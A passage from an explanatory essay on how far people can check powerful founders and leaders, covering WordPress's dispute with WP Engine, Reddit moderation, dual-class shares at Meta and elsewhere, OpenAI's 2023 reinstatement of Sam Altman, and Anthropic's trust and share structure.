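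WP Engine was still free to use the code. But most WordPress sites get their plugins, such as contact forms and online shops, from a directory on WordPress.org, which Mullenweg personally controlled. He blocked WP Engine from it, so the company's customers could no longer update their plugins in the usual way. In October WordPress.org took over the directory page of a popular plugin owned by WP Engine and put its own fork there. Anyone could have copied the plugin, but delivering the copy to more than two million sites as if it were a routine update required control of the directory.

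Mullenweg's complaint that some companies profit from open-source software without giving much back is common, and he could fairly ask why he should run a free service for a competitor. But WP Engine's customers had built their sites assuming the directory was open to everybody. WP Engine's right to fork the code did not protect it, so it had to go to court. In December 2024 a federal judge ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore WP Engine's access and return the plugin page while the lawsuit continued.

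In the example of the 100 contributors, suppose the project's name and directory are worth 30 to each of them, and a fork would have neither. Even if all 100 left together, the fork would be worth only 70 to each, less than the 80 they get by staying. The leader can make each contributor worse off by up to 30 before they would gain by leaving together. In June 2025 some WordPress developers launched FAIR, a way to distribute plugins without a single central directory. If enough people adopt it, Mullenweg will have less power even over users who never leave WordPress.

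### Are online communities feudal by default?

The media scholar Nathan Schneider thinks most online communities give their founders too much power. In a 2021 article he contrasted these communities with his mother's garden club, which has bylaws and elected officers. Software for online groups usually gives complete control to whoever starts the group, who can then share power or take it back. Schneider calls this "implicit feudalism". On Reddit, a site made up of discussion groups, a group's founder can remove any moderator who joined later, but the members cannot remove the founder. They can complain or leave. Schneider and the social scientist Seth Frey distinguish complaints, which the founder may ignore, from "effective voice", which changes the decision.

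Members who leave can start another group in a minute, but they can't take the old group's members or years of useful posts with them. The founders also answer to the company that runs the site. In June 2023 thousands of Reddit groups shut down in protest at the company's new charges for outside apps. Reddit told moderators it could replace those who kept their groups closed, and most groups soon reopened.

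People who share advice about houseplants may not want to hold elections, and little is at stake if the founder is unreasonable. In his 2024 book *Governable Spaces*, Schneider raises a larger worry, similar to Mill's, that people who spend much of their lives in communities they have no part in governing may lose the habit of governing anything. He would like the software to make elections and juries as easy to set up as an all-powerful administrator. That option seems worth having even for groups that would never use it.

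### Founders with more votes than shares

Dual-class shares let founders keep control of a company after selling most of it. Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 60 million with one vote each. She owns about 14 per cent of the company but has 62.5 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders can't elect a director without her agreement. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The figure was about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

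Shareholders who dislike the founder's decisions can sell their shares in seconds. In an ordinary company, managers can eventually lose their jobs this way, because selling can lower the share price and attract buyers who may take over the company and replace them. A founder with most of the votes can block a takeover, and the new shareholders have no more power to remove her than the old ones had.

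Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, although he owns less than 15 per cent of its shares. In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He stayed in charge but responded by cutting costs, and dismissed more than 11,000 employees that November. In 2023 the shares nearly tripled. Investors who sold put some pressure on him because he was a large shareholder and Meta paid its staff partly in shares.

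Investors who sell in protest sometimes hurt the wrong people. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that several American states responded by divesting almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Losing these investors was a problem for Unilever, which could not easily remove the board.

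### Does a founder's control get worse with age?

Defenders of extra votes usually argue that these votes protect founders from shareholder pressure, a defence also mentioned in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A founder can then spend years on a project that investors would have cancelled. In 2006 Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook, although some of the people around him wanted to sell.

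Evidence from young companies is consistent with this defence. Ritter found that technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class of shares did 2.4 points worse than comparable stocks. But investors are most likely to accept a founder's demand for extra votes when they badly want to own the company, so those companies may have done better even without the extra votes.

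The advantage doesn't seem to last. The economists Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more when they went public than similar companies with one class of shares, but their lead tended to disappear over the following years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the commission that regulates American stock markets, compared companies whose founders had extra votes forever with companies whose extra votes would expire. The two groups had similar valuations at first, but seven or more years after going public, the companies with permanent extra votes were worth much less relative to their assets. Founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways, so this is suggestive but not conclusive.

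The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explained in 2017 why a founder's permanent control might do more harm as time passes. A founder who understood a new market at thirty may misjudge a very different one at sixty, and may leave control to children with no talent for business. Sumner Redstone controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS into his nineties, while others fought in court over whether he was mentally competent.

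Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping their votes. Suppose the enjoyment of owning a film studio is worth $20 million to a founder, but buying one would reduce the company's value by $100 million. If she owns 30 per cent of the company, the purchase costs her $30 million, so she decides against it. Once she has sold down to 10 per cent, it costs her only $10 million, so she buys the studio and the other shareholders lose $90 million.

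For the same reason, she won't give up her extra votes. She would lose all her control and get only a tenth of any rise in the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want the extra votes to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

Founders can reply that investors knew the terms and paid a price that reflected them. This is a fair answer to investors who chose the shares themselves, but not to people whose pension funds buy shares in every large company. It also doesn't answer a machinist whose factory closes because of the founder's bad judgement and who may never have owned a share.

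### Better and worse results under powerful chief executives

A chief executive can be powerful without extra votes. In a 2005 study of large American companies, the economists Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on its board, or also held the titles of chair and president. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable stock returns. They were more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers, but the study did not find that they did worse on average.

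One explanation is that a chief executive who has to persuade others ends up compromising, and compromises are rarely brilliant or disastrous. Another is that founders run riskier businesses. The researchers tried to allow for such differences, but they couldn't remove all of them by comparing existing companies.

The pattern resembles the greater variation in growth among autocracies. Here too, investors can spread their risk, but the engineer has only one employer.

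### How did OpenAI's employees bring back Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, and Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. At the time, OpenAI's business belonged to a non-profit whose mission was to benefit humanity and whose directors answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had promised the company about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

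By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The threat worked because the board depended on the employees, and the employees could move to Microsoft. Microsoft had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so they could have continued much of their work there. This made leaving closer to a fork than to an ordinary resignation. Each employee also had less to lose by leaving if the others left, because shares in a company with no staff would be worth very little. Some may have signed mainly because almost everyone else had.

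In this case, the threat to leave protected the chief executive from the only people with the legal power to dismiss him, rather than restraining him. That may have been a good result if the employees knew better than the directors how well he ran the company. But many employees also had a great deal of money at stake, and the board was supposed to consider people who did not.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

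Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | Do the shares carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board seats | No |
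| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of most other votes, including those for the remaining directors | No |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9 per cent of most other votes | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |

Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he is insulated from public shareholders but not, on paper, from the trust.

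The trust's position is less secure than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic's employees could help do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

The founders also limit one another. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. This is a kind of expiry condition, but unlike the one Bebchuk and Kastiel want, it has no date and gives other shareholders no say, so the founders could keep control for decades.

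They could also do so with very little of their own money at stake. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company between them, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their share. They would then own about 2 per cent, so a decision that made the company worth $1 billion less would cost them about $20 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about this combination of control and a small stake. But Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and founders who lose little when profits fall may be more willing to give up profits for that purpose, though public shareholders have to trust them with that decision.

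Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed a sale of shares at $83 each, which comes to about $94 billion. People who can sell their shares at any time seem to accept having almost no say in how a company is run.

### People with nothing to withdraw

Someone who drinks from the river downstream of the bed factory may never have worked there, bought a bed or owned a share. If the factory pollutes the river, she has no job to quit, purchases to stop or shares to sell. Board seats for workers, like those in Germany, would not represent her either.

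The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* that the founders of the largest technology companies now have this kind of power over millions of people who cannot avoid its effects. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, fled a campaign of killing and arson by the army. Facebook admitted the following year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its site to incite violence there. Rohingya without Facebook accounts could still be harmed by that violence, so they could not protect themselves by leaving the site.

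A company can promise to consider the people it affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, so the other people affected have to rely on the directors' conscience or on other laws.

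Those laws can be strong. The woman by the river can sue the factory, complain to a regulator and vote for politicians who promise cleaner water. Cohen thinks ordinary economic regulation largely fails to limit the power of technology founders, which seems too pessimistic, at least for rich countries. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. But that regulator answers to governments that Europeans elect. Most Rohingya could not vote in Myanmar, where they had no citizenship, or in the United States, where Facebook is based.
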